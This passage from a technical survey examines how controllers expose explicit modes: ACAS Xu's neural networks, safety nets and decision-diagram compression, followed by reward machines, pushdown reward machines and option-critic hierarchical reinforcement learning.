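Let $p$ be the previous advisory, $k(\tau)$ the number of the nearest of the nine values of $\tau$, and $x$ the other five variables. If $f_{p,k}$ is the network for that combination, the basic logic is

$$a = \arg\min_{a'} \; f_{p,\,k(\tau)}(x)_{a'}, \qquad p_{\text{next}} = a.$$

The costs in this formula are learned, but the set of advisories, the memory of the last advisory, the choice of network, and the final minimum are explicit. An engineer can read all four in a few lines of code.

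The controller has 45 networks but only five modes, one for each previous advisory. The previous advisory persists from one second to the next, but the system chooses among the nine values of $\tau$ each second using only the latest measurement. Each mode therefore has an in-mode controller made up of nine networks.

The next mode is always the advisory just issued. Like any rule that picks the best score and breaks ties, this one passes the checks for completeness and determinism. But the conditions for each change are only implicit in the costs. In the parking machine, an engineer can read that the car changes direction when the gap in front shrinks to 0.31. The ACAS Xu code contains no such number for the distance at which a weak left turn becomes a strong one. That boundary depends on five variables, and thousands of weights determine its shape.

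An engineer can draw parts of the boundary by running a network for many intruder positions and colouring each one by the advisory the network gives. Julian and colleagues did this to compare the networks with the table. Each plot shows two dimensions and holds the rest constant, so covering all the dimensions would take an enormous number of plots.

A search like Rushby's for mode confusion would have to cover all 25 pairs of previous and next advisory, unless written restrictions rule some out. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes a restriction in the related system for vertical manoeuvres that rules out some sequences, such as an instruction to climb immediately after one to descend strongly. The code applies such a restriction after the networks run, so it holds whatever scores they produce.

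If a measured $\tau$ falls halfway between two of the nine values, a little noise could also make the system alternate between the two corresponding networks. These networks were trained on separate data, so they may give different advisories for almost the same situation. Hysteresis in the choice of network would reduce the switching, but the system would sometimes use a network whose $\tau$ was no longer the nearest to the measured value.

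### Written corrections to learned costs

The 2018 networks did not work well in simulation at first, partly because of two written rules that adjust the costs. Julian and colleagues use scores instead of costs, where higher is better, but the logic is the same.

One rule penalises "clear of conflict" during an alert when the two aircraft would pass within 4,000 feet of each other if they kept flying straight. This keeps the system from ending an alert too early. The penalty starts abruptly at 4,000 feet, and the networks could not reproduce that jump well. Training them to fit it also made them less accurate elsewhere.

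Ordinary code can calculate how close two aircraft will pass if they fly straight, so Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and used code to calculate the distance and add the penalty to the network's output. This gave the networks a smoother function to learn and made the penalty exact.

The other rule belongs to a group of adjustments called online costs, which the system applies in flight so that designers can tune it without recalculating the whole table. After a strong turn, this rule makes the system less likely to choose "clear of conflict" or a weak turn. The situation therefore has to improve more before the system stops a strong turn, an effect somewhat like hysteresis.

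This rule had much less effect on the networks than on the table because the asymmetric loss had made the networks exaggerate the difference between the best advisory and the others. For example, an adjustment of 2 changes the result when the best advisory leads by 1 in the table, but not when the network has widened that lead to 3. The fix was to include the online costs when determining the best advisory for the training loss.

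The researchers tested each version in 10 million simulated encounters. A "split" alert is one that the system interrupts with "clear of conflict" before the danger has passed.

| Version | Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters | Reversed turns | Split alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 1.472 | 2.70% | 9.69% |
| 45 networks, first attempt | 1.846 | 4.75% | 7.01% |
| Penalty moved into code | 1.564 | 4.35% | 7.54% |
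| Online costs also used in training | 1.451 | 3.14% | 8.01% |

The first attempt had 25% more near mid-air collisions than the table. The final version had about 1% fewer, but without a margin of error that difference is too small to count as an improvement. It also still reversed its turns more often than the table did. A network can still depend on a rule kept outside it, so if a designer later changes an online cost, the networks may need retraining before the change has its full effect.

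### Falling back on the table

Good results in simulation do not guarantee that the networks will choose a safe advisory in every state. Damour and colleagues therefore treat the table as the specification. They use the networks in states where the networks and the table agree, and store pieces of the table, which they call a safety net, for the rest.

Before flight, they divide the state space into boxes whose corners are grid points of the table. For each box $B$, they try to prove that

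$$\text{advisories}_{\text{network}}(B) \subseteq \text{advisories}_{\text{table}}(B).$$

The left side is the set of advisories the network could issue anywhere in the box, including between grid points. The right side contains the table's advisories for that box. If the proof fails, the box and its table entries go into the safety net. In flight, a checking module looks up whether the current state is in a stored box. If it is, the system uses the table entries, and otherwise it uses the network.

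The proofs take two stages. A fast program called DeepPoly first calculates a range that is certain to contain the network's outputs but may be too wide. It can therefore prove that a box is safe, but not that it is unsafe. Slower, exact solvers, including Reluplex, then examine the boxes that DeepPoly could not settle. For three sets of networks, DeepPoly took about 15 minutes and the exact solvers took 48 to 63 hours.

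The condition is looser where the table changes from one advisory to another. If the corners of a box have different advisories, the network may issue any of them anywhere in the box. This exception applied to about 13% of the boxes.

The proofs covered only $\tau = 0$ and one pair of speeds, 438 feet per second for the aircraft and 414 for the intruder. This left 304,000 boxes, compared with about 37 billion for all the speeds and values of $\tau$. Damour and colleagues argue that this pair of speeds is the worst case most of the time, which is not enough to guarantee the result at other speeds. A follow-up paper, *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, sets out how such evidence could support certification under an industry standard that was still in draft.

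The safety net is a fallback as described earlier, but it protects only against known disagreements between the network and the table. If the distance sensor gives a plausible but wrong reading, the checking module looks up the wrong box.

Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for two simplified, open-source systems based on early versions of ACAS X. They ran the networks at every grid point and stored a correction for every point where the advisory was wrong, rather than proving a property of each box. The horizontal system used 40 networks, which were right at 99.65% of the points, and took up 4.76 MiB including the corrections. The vertical system used nine networks, which were right at 97.77% of the points, and took up 222.83 MiB including the corrections. Its grid has about 36 million points, so an error rate of 2.2% leaves some 800,000 corrections, which make up over 99% of the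 system's total size.

Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 GiB needed for ACAS Xu's tables and report savings of almost a thousandfold for the horizontal system and nearly twentyfold for the vertical one. This comparison favors the networks, because the simplified systems have far fewer states than ACAS Xu. A plain array storing each grid point's advisory in one byte would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, less than the safety nets need. The researchers estimate that more compact storage would reduce the vertical system to about 20 MiB. Networks might save more on the full-size system, but the study did not build one.

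Their guarantee also holds only at grid points. In flight, the system first rounds each measured state to the nearest grid point, so it behaves just like a table that jumps from point to point. This loses the smooth behaviour between grid points that, according to Julian and colleagues, let the networks outperform the table.

### Replacing the networks with decision diagrams

Boniol and colleagues compress the tables exactly, without using networks. A binary decision diagram finds the advisory for a state through a series of yes-or-no tests on the binary digits that describe the state. When two branches lead to the same series of tests, the diagram stores that series once and both branches point to it. If the advisory is "clear of conflict" for every state beyond a certain distance, a few tests on the distance can determine the advisory for millions of states.

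Each state takes 30 binary digits, with four each for $\tau$ and the two speeds, and six each for the distance and the two angles. The researchers number the grid values so that neighbouring values differ in only one digit, so similar states are more likely to share branches. The diagram's size also depends on the order in which the digits are tested. For the table used after a strong right turn, a program that searches for a better order reduced the diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.

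The program put the tests on $\tau$ last. Boniol and colleagues take this to suggest that $\tau$ has limited influence on the advisory, and that splitting the networks by $\tau$ may not have been the best choice. This evidence is indirect because the program searches for a small diagram and does not measure influence.

Having one formula for each advisory let the researchers check the whole decision logic for completeness and determinism, and it passed both checks. The diagrams show exactly when one advisory changes to another, but only a computer can use them. Written as a program, the five diagrams come to about 1.5 million lines of C.

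| Representation | Size for each previous advisory | Same advisories as the table | Provides costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 944 MB | yes | yes |
| Nine networks | 0.5 MB | no | approximately |
| Nine networks with a safety net | at least 65 MB | yes, where the safety net covers the state | approximately |
| Decision diagram | 1.8–2.8 MB | yes | no |

The 65 MB comes from Arthur Clavière's doctoral thesis, which kept one of the table's variables fixed, so a complete safety net could be larger. The networks' figure counts only their weights, while the diagrams' figure is the size of the compiled program. Boniol and colleagues also point out that the table stores costs as well as advisories. They put the advisories' share of each table at about 94 MB. Compared with that share alone, the diagrams are roughly 34 to 52 times smaller, not several hundred times.

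The diagrams were also faster on average. On four small computers of the kind used in embedded systems, they took about 3 to 7 microseconds per decision, compared with 72 to 514 microseconds for the networks. With a single intruder, either is easily fast enough for a system that decides once a second.

### How far the networks and tables disagree

Boniol and colleagues compared five of the networks with the tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92.3% to 98.5% of states where the table gives "clear of conflict", but in only 57.4% to 70.0% of states where it calls for a turn.

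These figures may make the compression look worse than it is, because the networks and the tables may come from different versions of ACAS Xu. Boniol and colleagues cite a standard from December 2020 for the tables, while the networks are an older research set. The tables have ten values of $\tau$ and the networks have nine. The five tables cover about 449 million states, while the table in the 2016 and 2018 studies covered 120 million. Boniol and colleagues do not say that the versions match.

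The choice of test states raises another doubt. Each network learns the costs for one value of $\tau$, and the researchers tested only the first network for each table. They report testing it on all the states in each set and don't mention limiting those states to the network's own $\tau$. If the states included other values, some of the disagreements come from using the wrong network, which the real system would not do.

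Still, other evidence suggests that networks are less accurate where turns are needed. Damour and colleagues trained their own networks on the tables and found that agreement fell at shorter distances. Christensen and colleagues report that the two best designs in that study agreed with the tables 95.4% and 95.8% of the time overall. Such an average can hide serious errors, because "clear of conflict" accounts for 95% of the advisories beyond 10,000 feet. The single large network from 2016 matched 90–94% of turning advisories on its own table, well above the 57–70% for the networks Boniol and colleagues tested, but it was also much larger than those networks.

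### Properties that fail on the tables

The diagrams make it possible to check a rule against every state in a table. Let $D$ be the diagram for the table, $P$ the conditions under which the rule applies, and $R$ the result it requires. The rule holds if no state satisfies

$$D \wedge P \wedge \neg R.$$

If some state does, the diagram yields it as a counterexample.

Boniol and colleagues tested ten properties that other researchers had written for the networks and checked with Reluplex. Six held for every table to which they applied. The other four failed on at least one table:

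| Property | Previous advisories for which it failed |
|---|---|
| 1 | clear of conflict, strong left, strong right |
| 2 | clear of conflict, strong left, strong right |
| 5 | weak right, strong right |
| 7 | weak left, weak right |

The researchers looked up the counterexamples in the original tables and confirmed they were genuine. Not all the failures contradict the earlier results, because the Reluplex study had checked several properties on only some of the 45 networks. A property that holds after a "clear of conflict" advisory may be unreasonable when the aircraft is already turning, since continuing the turn can be safer than changing direction.

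Boniol and colleagues leave open whether the tables or the properties should count as correct. The safety net guarantees agreement with the table, so it reproduces any mistakes in it. Somebody who knows how aircraft should behave has to examine each counterexample and decide whether to change the table or the property.

The diagrams can also handle rules that compare two variables. Boniol and colleagues added a rule that the system should give "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly behind the aircraft and flying in nearly the same direction, no faster than the aircraft. All five tables satisfied this rule.

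### More than one intruder

The diagrams store only the best advisory, which is not enough when several intruders are nearby. ACAS Xu calculates a set of costs for each intruder and combines them, either by adding them up or by taking the highest cost of each advisory. Suppose there are two intruders, A and B, and three possible actions:

| | Left | Right | Straight on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost for intruder A | 2 | 3 | 9 |
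| Cost for intruder B | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Sum | 11 | 6 | 11 |
| Highest | 9 | 3 | 9 |

The best action is to turn left for A alone and to fly straight for B alone. A right turn is best for the two together by either method, but a controller that has only the best action for each intruder can't find it. The networks can handle such cases because they keep approximate costs. In one simulation by Julian and colleagues, ten aircraft with randomly chosen positions and speeds all used the networks, and none came within 5,500 feet of another.

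Boniol and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Storing the lowest cost would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams much larger. Even with a single intruder, the lack of costs prevents the system from averaging over several possible states when the sensors are uncertain. Designers also can't adjust the costs in flight, so they would have to include any adjustment in the table before compressing it. The simplified systems of Christensen and colleagues have the same limitation, because their networks learned only which advisory is best.

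## Writing the stages of a task into the reward

The mode in ACAS Xu records the last advisory. In a controller trained with a reward machine, the mode is the machine's current state, which records how much of the task the agent has finished. The agent only has to learn how to act in each stage.

### The coffee task as a reward machine

*Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea with a simulated office, a grid on which an agent moves one cell at a time. Some cells contain coffee stations, one is marked as the office, and others contain decorations that break if the agent steps on them. One task is to fetch coffee and take it to the office cell without breaking anything.

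A reward machine for this task needs two working states and an end state:

| Current state | Events | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$, no coffee yet | decoration | end | 0 |
| $u_0$ | coffee, no decoration | $u_1$ | 0 |
| $u_0$ | neither | $u_0$ | 0 |
| $u_1$, carrying coffee | decoration | end | 0 |
| $u_1$ | office, no decoration | end | 1 |
| $u_1$ | neither | $u_1$ | 0 |

In general, a reward machine consists of a finite set of states $U$, a starting state $u_0$, a set $F$ of end states, and two functions, $\delta_u$ for the next state and $\delta_r$ for the reward. A separate labelling function $L$ turns each step, from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$, into the set of events that are true. In the simplest kind of machine,

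$$u' = \delta_u(u, L(s,a,s')), \qquad r = \delta_r(u, L(s,a,s')).$$

In a simple reward machine, each transition gives a fixed reward. In a general one, each machine state has its own reward function of the environment state $s$, the action $a$ and the next environment state $s'$, so a designer can also subtract a penalty for, say, the force a robot applies at its joints.

Since $\delta_u$ is a function, the machine is complete and deterministic. The coffee row therefore includes "no decoration", because a cell with both coffee and a decoration would otherwise satisfy two guards.

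### Pairing the machine with the environment

The agent receives a reward of 1 for entering the office with coffee and 0 for entering without it, although its position is the same in both cases. The reward therefore depends on the agent's history, which the standard model of reinforcement learning doesn't allow.

The solution is to treat the pair $\langle s, u \rangle$ as the state. While the machine is still running, the pair changes with probability

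$$p'(\langle s',u' \rangle \mid \langle s,u \rangle, a) = \begin{cases} p(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } u' = \delta_u(u, L(s,a,s')), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The machine state records the one relevant fact about the past, whether the agent has picked up coffee. The reward then depends only on the current pair of environment state and machine state, the action and the result. Every policy has the same expected return in this enlarged problem as in the original, so standard algorithms work on it and keep their guarantees. However, there are more states to learn over. On a grid of 12 by 9 cells, the two working machine states turn 108 environment states into 216 pairs.

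A finite machine can remember that something happened, or that several things happened in order, but it can't keep a count that has no upper limit.

### Learning every stage from each step

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate $q(s,u,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ now and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it moves the estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards

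$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s',u',a').$$

Applying this to the pairs teaches the agent only about its current stage. If it walks into the office without coffee, it learns that doing so earns nothing.

The 2018 paper's algorithm, Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), learns more from the same step. It keeps a separate value function $q_u$ for each machine state and works as follows:

1. The agent chooses an action using the value function of the current machine state, with an occasional random action to explore.
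2. The environment moves from $s$ to $s'$, and the labelling function reports the events.
3. For every machine state $u$, including those the agent is not in, the algorithm looks up the reward and next state $u'$ that these events would have produced. It then moves $q_u(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} q_{u'}(s',a')$.
4. The real machine moves to its own next state.

Suppose all estimates start at 0 and $\alpha$ is 0.5. When the agent enters the office without coffee, its estimate for that move in $u_0$ stays at 0, but its estimate for the same move in $u_1$ rises to 0.5. By the time it first finds coffee, it has already learned something about how to reach the office. This also works across tasks. With three office tasks, whose machines have 4, 4 and 5 states, every step updates 13 value functions, so the agent also learns about deliveries while it patrols.

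These imagined experiences are valid because the environment's transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s,a)$ do not involve $u$. If carrying coffee slowed a robot down, $s$ would have to include the load. Otherwise the algorithm would learn about walking with coffee from steps the robot took without it.

Toro Icarte and colleagues' later method, counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), gets the same effect with one value function that takes $u$ as an input. For each real step, CRM gives the learner one copy of the experience per machine state, with the reward and next state that would have followed from that machine state. When the values are stored in a table, CRM and QRM make identical updates, and both converge to an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Neither is guaranteed to do so with neural networks.

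QRM trains a separate network for each machine state, so each mode has its own controller, while CRM uses a single network for all the modes. On a task with moving balls, the two performed about equally well, but CRM needed three layers of 1,024 units, while QRM's networks had six layers of 64. CRM is much easier to add to existing algorithms, but QRM would suit an engineer who wants to test or replace the controller for a single stage.

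### One option per transition

Hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM), from the same later paper, trains one option for each transition between machine states, such as "get from $u_0$ to $u_1$". An option ends as soon as the machine changes state. A higher-level policy chooses among the options available in the current machine state. If the agent has to collect both coffee and mail, this policy can learn to start with whichever is closer.

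Each option learns from the ordinary reward plus a bonus for causing its own transition. The bonus speeds up learning because the agent receives some reward before it finishes the whole task. However, the bonus doesn't depend on what happens after the transition, so it doesn't train the option to make later stages easier.

Suppose there are two coffee stations and no decorations in the way. One station is 3 steps away but 10 steps from the office, and the other is 5 steps away and only 2 from the office. With a discount factor of 0.9, a bonus of 1 for getting coffee, and no discount on the first step:

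| Station | Steps to coffee | Steps from there to office | Value of bonus at start | Value of final reward at start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer | 3 | 10 | $0.9^2 = 0.81$ | $0.9^{12} = 0.28$ |
| Farther | 5 | 2 | $0.9^4 = 0.66$ | $0.9^6 = 0.53$ |

The option for getting coffee goes to the nearer station, where its bonus is worth more. The agent then has to walk 10 steps, so the delivery is worth about half what it could have been. The higher-level policy can't correct this because it chooses whether to get coffee but not where. QRM and CRM avoid the mistake because their estimates for $u_0$ include the value of continuing in $u_1$, which is 0.90 at the farther station and 0.39 at the nearer one.

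Thomas Dietterich, who developed the hierarchical learning method MAXQ, named this kind of result recursive optimality. Each sub-policy is the best for its own subtask, given the sub-policies it relies on, but the overall policy may not be the best that the hierarchy allows. In this example, a designer who noticed the problem could fix the division by giving the two stations different events and machine states. The higher-level policy could then learn which of the two options is better, but the machine would need more states.

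### How the methods performed

Toro Icarte and colleagues found the same weakness in a simulated cheetah-like robot with six joints. It had to run back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps. The robot averaged about 9 laps with CRM and about 6 with HRM. The CRM policy slowed down before each turning point, while the HRM policy arrived at full speed and overshot. Without either method, the standard algorithm they build on was still no better than random after 30 million steps.

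HRM did best when the robot had to run past a series of marked points and received its main reward only at the last one. Running to each point quickly was close to the best way to reach the end. HRM finished in fewer than 90 steps. CRM needed about 120 in some runs and was unreliable, because imagining the robot at another stage seldom produced a reward it could learn from.

In 60 runs on four office tasks, CRM quickly learned to solve all of them optimally, while HRM learned faster at first but converged to worse policies. On ten crafting tasks in a grid world modelled on Minecraft, both far outperformed plain Q-learning, which made almost no progress. CRM also performed best on ten tasks that involved touching moving balls in a given order. Both methods need more computation per step, since CRM makes an update for every machine state and HRM for every transition.

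### What a reader can check

An engineer can verify from the coffee task's table alone that only one row gives a nonzero reward, that the agent can reach $u_1$ only by getting coffee, and that breaking a decoration ends the episode. The agent therefore can't earn a reward after breaking a decoration. A program can run the same check on a machine too large to read.

These are facts about the reward, and a badly trained policy can still step on a decoration. The network's weights, not the machine, determine which route the agent takes to the coffee and how close it passes to a vase, just as network weights determine the choices within each mode of ACAS Xu.

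Even the rewards can mislead someone who reads them one transition at a time. To speed up learning, Toro Icarte and colleagues sometimes add $\gamma \Phi(u') - \Phi(u)$ to the reward, where $\Phi$ is a number calculated for each machine state. For the coffee task with $\gamma = 0.9$, $\Phi$ is −0.9 in $u_0$, −1 in $u_1$ and 0 at the end. Breaking a decoration in $u_0$ then earns 0.9, which wrongly suggests that the agent should break decorations.

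But the discounted extras add up to 0.9 whatever the agent does. Breaking a decoration on the first step gives 0.9 immediately. Wandering forever without coffee gives 0.09 per step, and $0.09 + 0.081 + 0.0729 + \dots$ also comes to 0.9. The extras therefore can't change which policy is best. They helped in the grid worlds but not in the continuous tasks.

### When the detectors are wrong

The policy still needs the machine's state after training, so the labelling function has to work for as long as the controller runs. If the coffee detector misses a pick-up, the machine stays in $u_0$ and the agent keeps looking for coffee it is already carrying. If the detector reports a pick-up that didn't happen, the agent heads for the office without coffee, while a display of the machine state would show "carrying coffee".

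Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, replace the single machine state with a belief, a probability for each state. If $b(u)$ is the present belief and the detectors give the set of events $\ell$ the probability $P(\ell)$, the next belief is

$$b'(u') = \sum_{u,\,\ell \,:\, \delta_u(u,\ell) = u'} P(\ell)\, b(u).$$

In one example from Parac and colleagues, the agent reaches a coffee station and the detector puts the probability of coffee at 0.65. The belief in "carrying coffee" rises from almost 0 to 0.65. The agent then pushes against a wall, stays in the same cell and gets the same reading twice more. The belief rises to 0.88 and then 0.96 without any new evidence, because the formula wrongly treats repeated readings of one cell as independent. Parac and colleagues report that this made little practical difference in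 their experiments.

A simpler approach is to accept an event when its probability exceeds a threshold. With detectors that were 80% reliable, a threshold of 0.7 worked well, but one of 0.9 rejected every event and made learning impossible.

A controller that uses a belief is no longer in exactly one of a few modes, because its policy network receives the whole list of stage probabilities, which can take infinitely many values. A display could show the most probable stage, but the network may act differently when that stage's probability is 55% than when it is 95%.

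Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026), in *RM-VLM*, measured what labelling errors cost when the events come from camera images. A vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input, decided which events each image showed. The researchers then trained policies for a simulated robot arm from recorded data. The table gives the average success rates over five training runs:

| Task | Labels taken as correct | Plain belief | Belief with added knowledge | Perfect labels |
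|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and window | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close and lock both | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Put cube in drawer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Put cube in drawer, open window | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The added knowledge includes, for example, that a drawer must be unlocked before it can open, so a false report of an open drawer cannot end the task early. A belief without this knowledge did no better than trusting the labels. Even the best version's success rate fell by almost half on the closing task, because the vision model was least reliable at recognising a closed drawer or window. The choice of method made little difference in the two other test domains, where the labels were more accurate.

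The best version also requires the rates at which the vision model misses each event or reports it when it didn't happen. Parac, Ardon and colleagues estimated these rates from correctly labeled recordings, so the method still depends on some outside source of correct labels.

### Machines that an algorithm infers

Writing a reward machine by hand requires knowing the stages of the task. Prob-IRM, a method by Parac and colleagues, instead infers the machine while the agent learns. For each episode, it records the detected events, their probabilities, and whether the episode succeeded, failed or did neither. A logic-learning program then looks for a short set of rules that explains most of the records, with a penalty for each one left unexplained. If the machine's beliefs conflict too often with how episodes end, the program infers a new machine and the policy starts training again.

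On two office delivery tasks, the inferred machines led to about the same final performance as hand-written ones, whether the detectors were 100%, 90% or 80% reliable. Training took longer because the machine had to be inferred first. On a four-stop patrol, performance dropped when the detectors were 80% reliable, which the researchers attribute to one difficult starting configuration. An older method that treats every label as correct did well on the office tasks without noise, but noise made it much worse. A recurrent network, which has memory but no machine, failed on all the office tasks but did better on two of the three tasks with moving balls.

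These results make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the main tests added noise only to the detectors for the first event or events the task required. When Parac and colleagues used 80% reliable detectors and lengthened the patrol, performance was high for up to three stops, began to fall at four and collapsed at five. Each added stage makes episodes without labelling errors rarer, and the program needs enough of these episodes to find the right machine.

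In one test, the inferred machine outperformed the correct hand-written one. The hand-written coffee machine could jump straight from start to finish if it detected coffee and the office together. Because both detectors were noisy, each step slightly raised the believed probability that this jump had happened, and the episode sometimes ended early as a result. This probability built up more slowly in the inferred machine.

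An inferred machine can also leave out a stage. Suppose the agent can reach the office only by passing the coffee station. A machine that tracks only arrival at the office, not coffee, explains every recorded episode, and the program selects it because it is shorter. Someone reading that machine would wrongly conclude that coffee plays no part in the task.

Noisy rewards cause a different problem. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025), the long version of a 2022 conference paper, describes an agent that finds equipment, mines ore and sells it at varying prices. The same events may earn 0.95 in one episode and 1 in the next. No ordinary reward machine fits both rewards, and a program that fits one to noisy rewards tends to keep adding states.

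Their solution attaches a distribution of rewards to each transition. A constraint solver looks for a machine with one state, then two, and so on, until the average reward of every transition is within a known error $\varepsilon$ of each reward observed there. In ten runs on the mining task, this method found the best policy sooner than one that replayed each surprising episode 20 times and averaged the results. In a farming task, the same sequence of events seldom recurred, so the averaging method got stuck waiting for five samples. A method for noise-free rewards ran out of time on both tasks. The new method provably converges if the noise has a known limit and doesn't hide the difference between two transitions' averages.

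### Machines that a language model writes

A language model can write the machine from a description of the task. Parac, Ardon and colleagues gave Gemma-4-31B, an open model, instructions such as "Place the cube into the drawer." In each of 120 attempts across 12 tasks, the model listed the events and then wrote the machine. In 114 attempts, the machine treated every sequence of events exactly as an expert's machine did. The other six machines were malformed, so an automatic format check could have caught them. When the model received the expert's list of events, all 120 machines were right.

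The success rates above do not measure the whole chain, because Parac, Ardon and colleagues trained the policies with the expert-written machines. The language model also had short, precise instructions. Given a vague request, it would have to infer the stages, and a format check would not catch a well-formed machine for the wrong task.

Dividing the work between a machine and a vision model seems to help. On the task of putting a cube in a drawer, policies trained this way succeeded 87% of the time. When the same vision model judged progress or success on the whole task instead, the policies succeeded at most 6% of the time. The machine tracks the history, so the vision model only has to identify what is in each picture.

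### Tasks that need a stack

Suppose an agent has to find a treasure in a maze and leave by retracing its path. A machine with a fixed number of states can't store arbitrarily long paths. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack, a list that the machine can change only by adding or removing symbols at the top. On the way in, the machine adds each move to the stack. On the way out, the top symbol is the next move to undo, and the machine removes it once the agent has undone that move.

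A policy that takes the whole stack as input has far too much to learn, since 20 moves in four directions can form about 1.1 trillion paths. In the maze, the policy needs only the top symbol. Varricchione and colleagues give a general test for whether the top $k$ symbols are enough. After limiting the stack's height, they compute the best actions using the whole stack and check whether any symbol below the top $k$ changes them.

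The policy that saw only the top symbol learned to solve mazes of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 cells, while the policy that saw the whole stack solved only the smallest. An alternative that encodes the path in counters also solved at most the smallest maze, but updating the counters was slow, which put it at a disadvantage because episodes had a time limit. In a delivery task, hierarchical policies trained on four deliveries eventually completed eight.

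A policy that sees only the top symbol still has a finite set of modes, one for each combination of machine state and top symbol. But the current mode and the latest events no longer determine the next mode. When the machine removes a symbol, the next mode depends on the symbol underneath, which may have been there for hundreds of steps. A person can still read the rule, but a search like Rushby's, which tries every combination of states, would finish only if the height of the stack were limited.

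## Training a policy that announces its current option

A hierarchical policy takes its modes from its options, whereas a controller trained with a reward machine takes them from the stages of the task. The policy can display the name or number of the option it is running. How much an observer can learn from this display depends on where the options came from.

### An option as a mode

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) extends the usual notion of an action to include options, which are policies for acting over a period of time. These policies are closed-loop, meaning they keep responding to new observations while they run. *Options of Interest* (Khetarpal, Klissarov and colleagues, 2020) describes an option $\omega$ as a set of starting states, an internal policy $\pi_\omega(a \mid s)$ and a termination condition $\beta_\omega(s)$, which is the probability that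 the option ends on reaching state $s$.

When an option ends, a higher-level policy $\pi_\Omega(\omega \mid s)$, called the selector here, chooses the next one. The running option is the controller's mode, and its internal policy is the in-mode controller. The transition rule combines the termination condition, the starting sets and the selector. If $\omega$ is running and the environment reaches $s'$, then $\omega'$ runs next with probability

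$$P(\omega' \mid \omega, s') = \underbrace{(1-\beta_\omega(s'))\,\mathbf{1}[\omega'=\omega]}_{\text{the option continues}} + \underbrace{\beta_\omega(s')\,\pi_\Omega(\omega' \mid s')}_{\text{it ends and the selector chooses}}.$$

When an option ends, the selector may choose it again. If an option ends with probability 0.2 and the selector picks it again half the time, the display stays the same with probability $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$. Two runs with identical observations can pass through different options unless all the probabilities are 0 or 1.

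The starting sets work like guards, so they need a completeness check. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a condition borrowed from robotics that requires the region where an option ends to lie entirely inside the starting set of at least one other option. The controller can then always start another option when one ends.

### Options with names and options with numbers

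The technical report *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs* gives picking up an object and travelling to a distant city as examples of options. Its framework allows a designer to supply options in advance, an agent to learn them, or both.

Options that a designer defines come with names. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the hard-to-interpret forces at a robot's joints with skills such as "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor". A person can follow and correct a description written in terms of such skills. HRM's options also have a clear meaning, because each one belongs to a transition in a written reward machine.

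The drawback is that the designer may choose poor options. Klissarov and colleagues describe a robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors. If a door sticks and needs a push and a jiggle, the skill may fail where a policy free to choose every movement would have succeeded. A poor set of options can also make an agent explore very inefficiently.

An agent that learns its options from reward alone avoids these mistakes, but its display can only show something like "option 3". Somebody then has to watch the robot to work out what option 3 does, which explicit modes were supposed to make unnecessary.

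### How option-critic learns

Pierre-Luc Bacon, Jean Harb and Doina Precup introduced the best-known method of this kind in *The Option-Critic Architecture* (2016). The designer sets the number of options and supplies no subgoals or extra rewards. Training repeats these steps:

1. The selector chooses an option $\omega$ for the current state $s$.
2. The option's internal policy chooses an action $a$, and the environment returns a reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
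3. The critic, a learned estimate of future returns, updates $Q_\Omega(s,\omega)$, the value of running $\omega$ from $s$, and $Q_U(s,\omega,a)$, the value of doing so with $a$ as the first action. It moves the second estimate towards $$r + \gamma\left[(1-\beta_\omega(s'))\,Q_\Omega(s',\omega) + \beta_\omega(s')\,V_\Omega(s')\right],$$ where $V_\Omega(s')$ is the value of letting the selector choose again.
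4. The internal policy makes $a$ more likely if $Q_U(s,\omega,a)$ is higher than $Q_\Omega(s,\omega)$, and less likely if it is lower.
5. The termination probability $\beta_\omega(s')$ falls if $Q_\Omega(s',\omega) - V_\Omega(s')$ is positive and rises if it is negative.
6. The option ends with probability $\beta_\omega(s')$. If it ends, the agent returns to step 1, and otherwise to step 2.

The fifth step is specific to options. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) explains that an option runs longer in states where it is worth more than a newly chosen option.

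Suppose two options have values of 10 and 8 in some state, and the selector picks the better one 95% of the time. Choosing again is worth an average of $0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times 8 = 9.9$. The better option has an advantage of 0.1 over choosing again, so training makes it slightly less likely to end in that state. The other option has an advantage of −1.9, which makes it more likely to end.

### Options that last one step or a whole episode

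In that example, the better option had a positive advantage only because the selector sometimes chose the worse one. If $V_\Omega$ is the value of the best option, no option can have a positive advantage. The update can then only raise the termination probability, so the options shrink towards a single step. Switching carries no penalty, so choosing again at every step does not lower the agent's estimated return.

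*Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) gives a more general reason. Single actions are enough to solve any Markov decision process optimally, so options trained only to increase the return tend to disappear.

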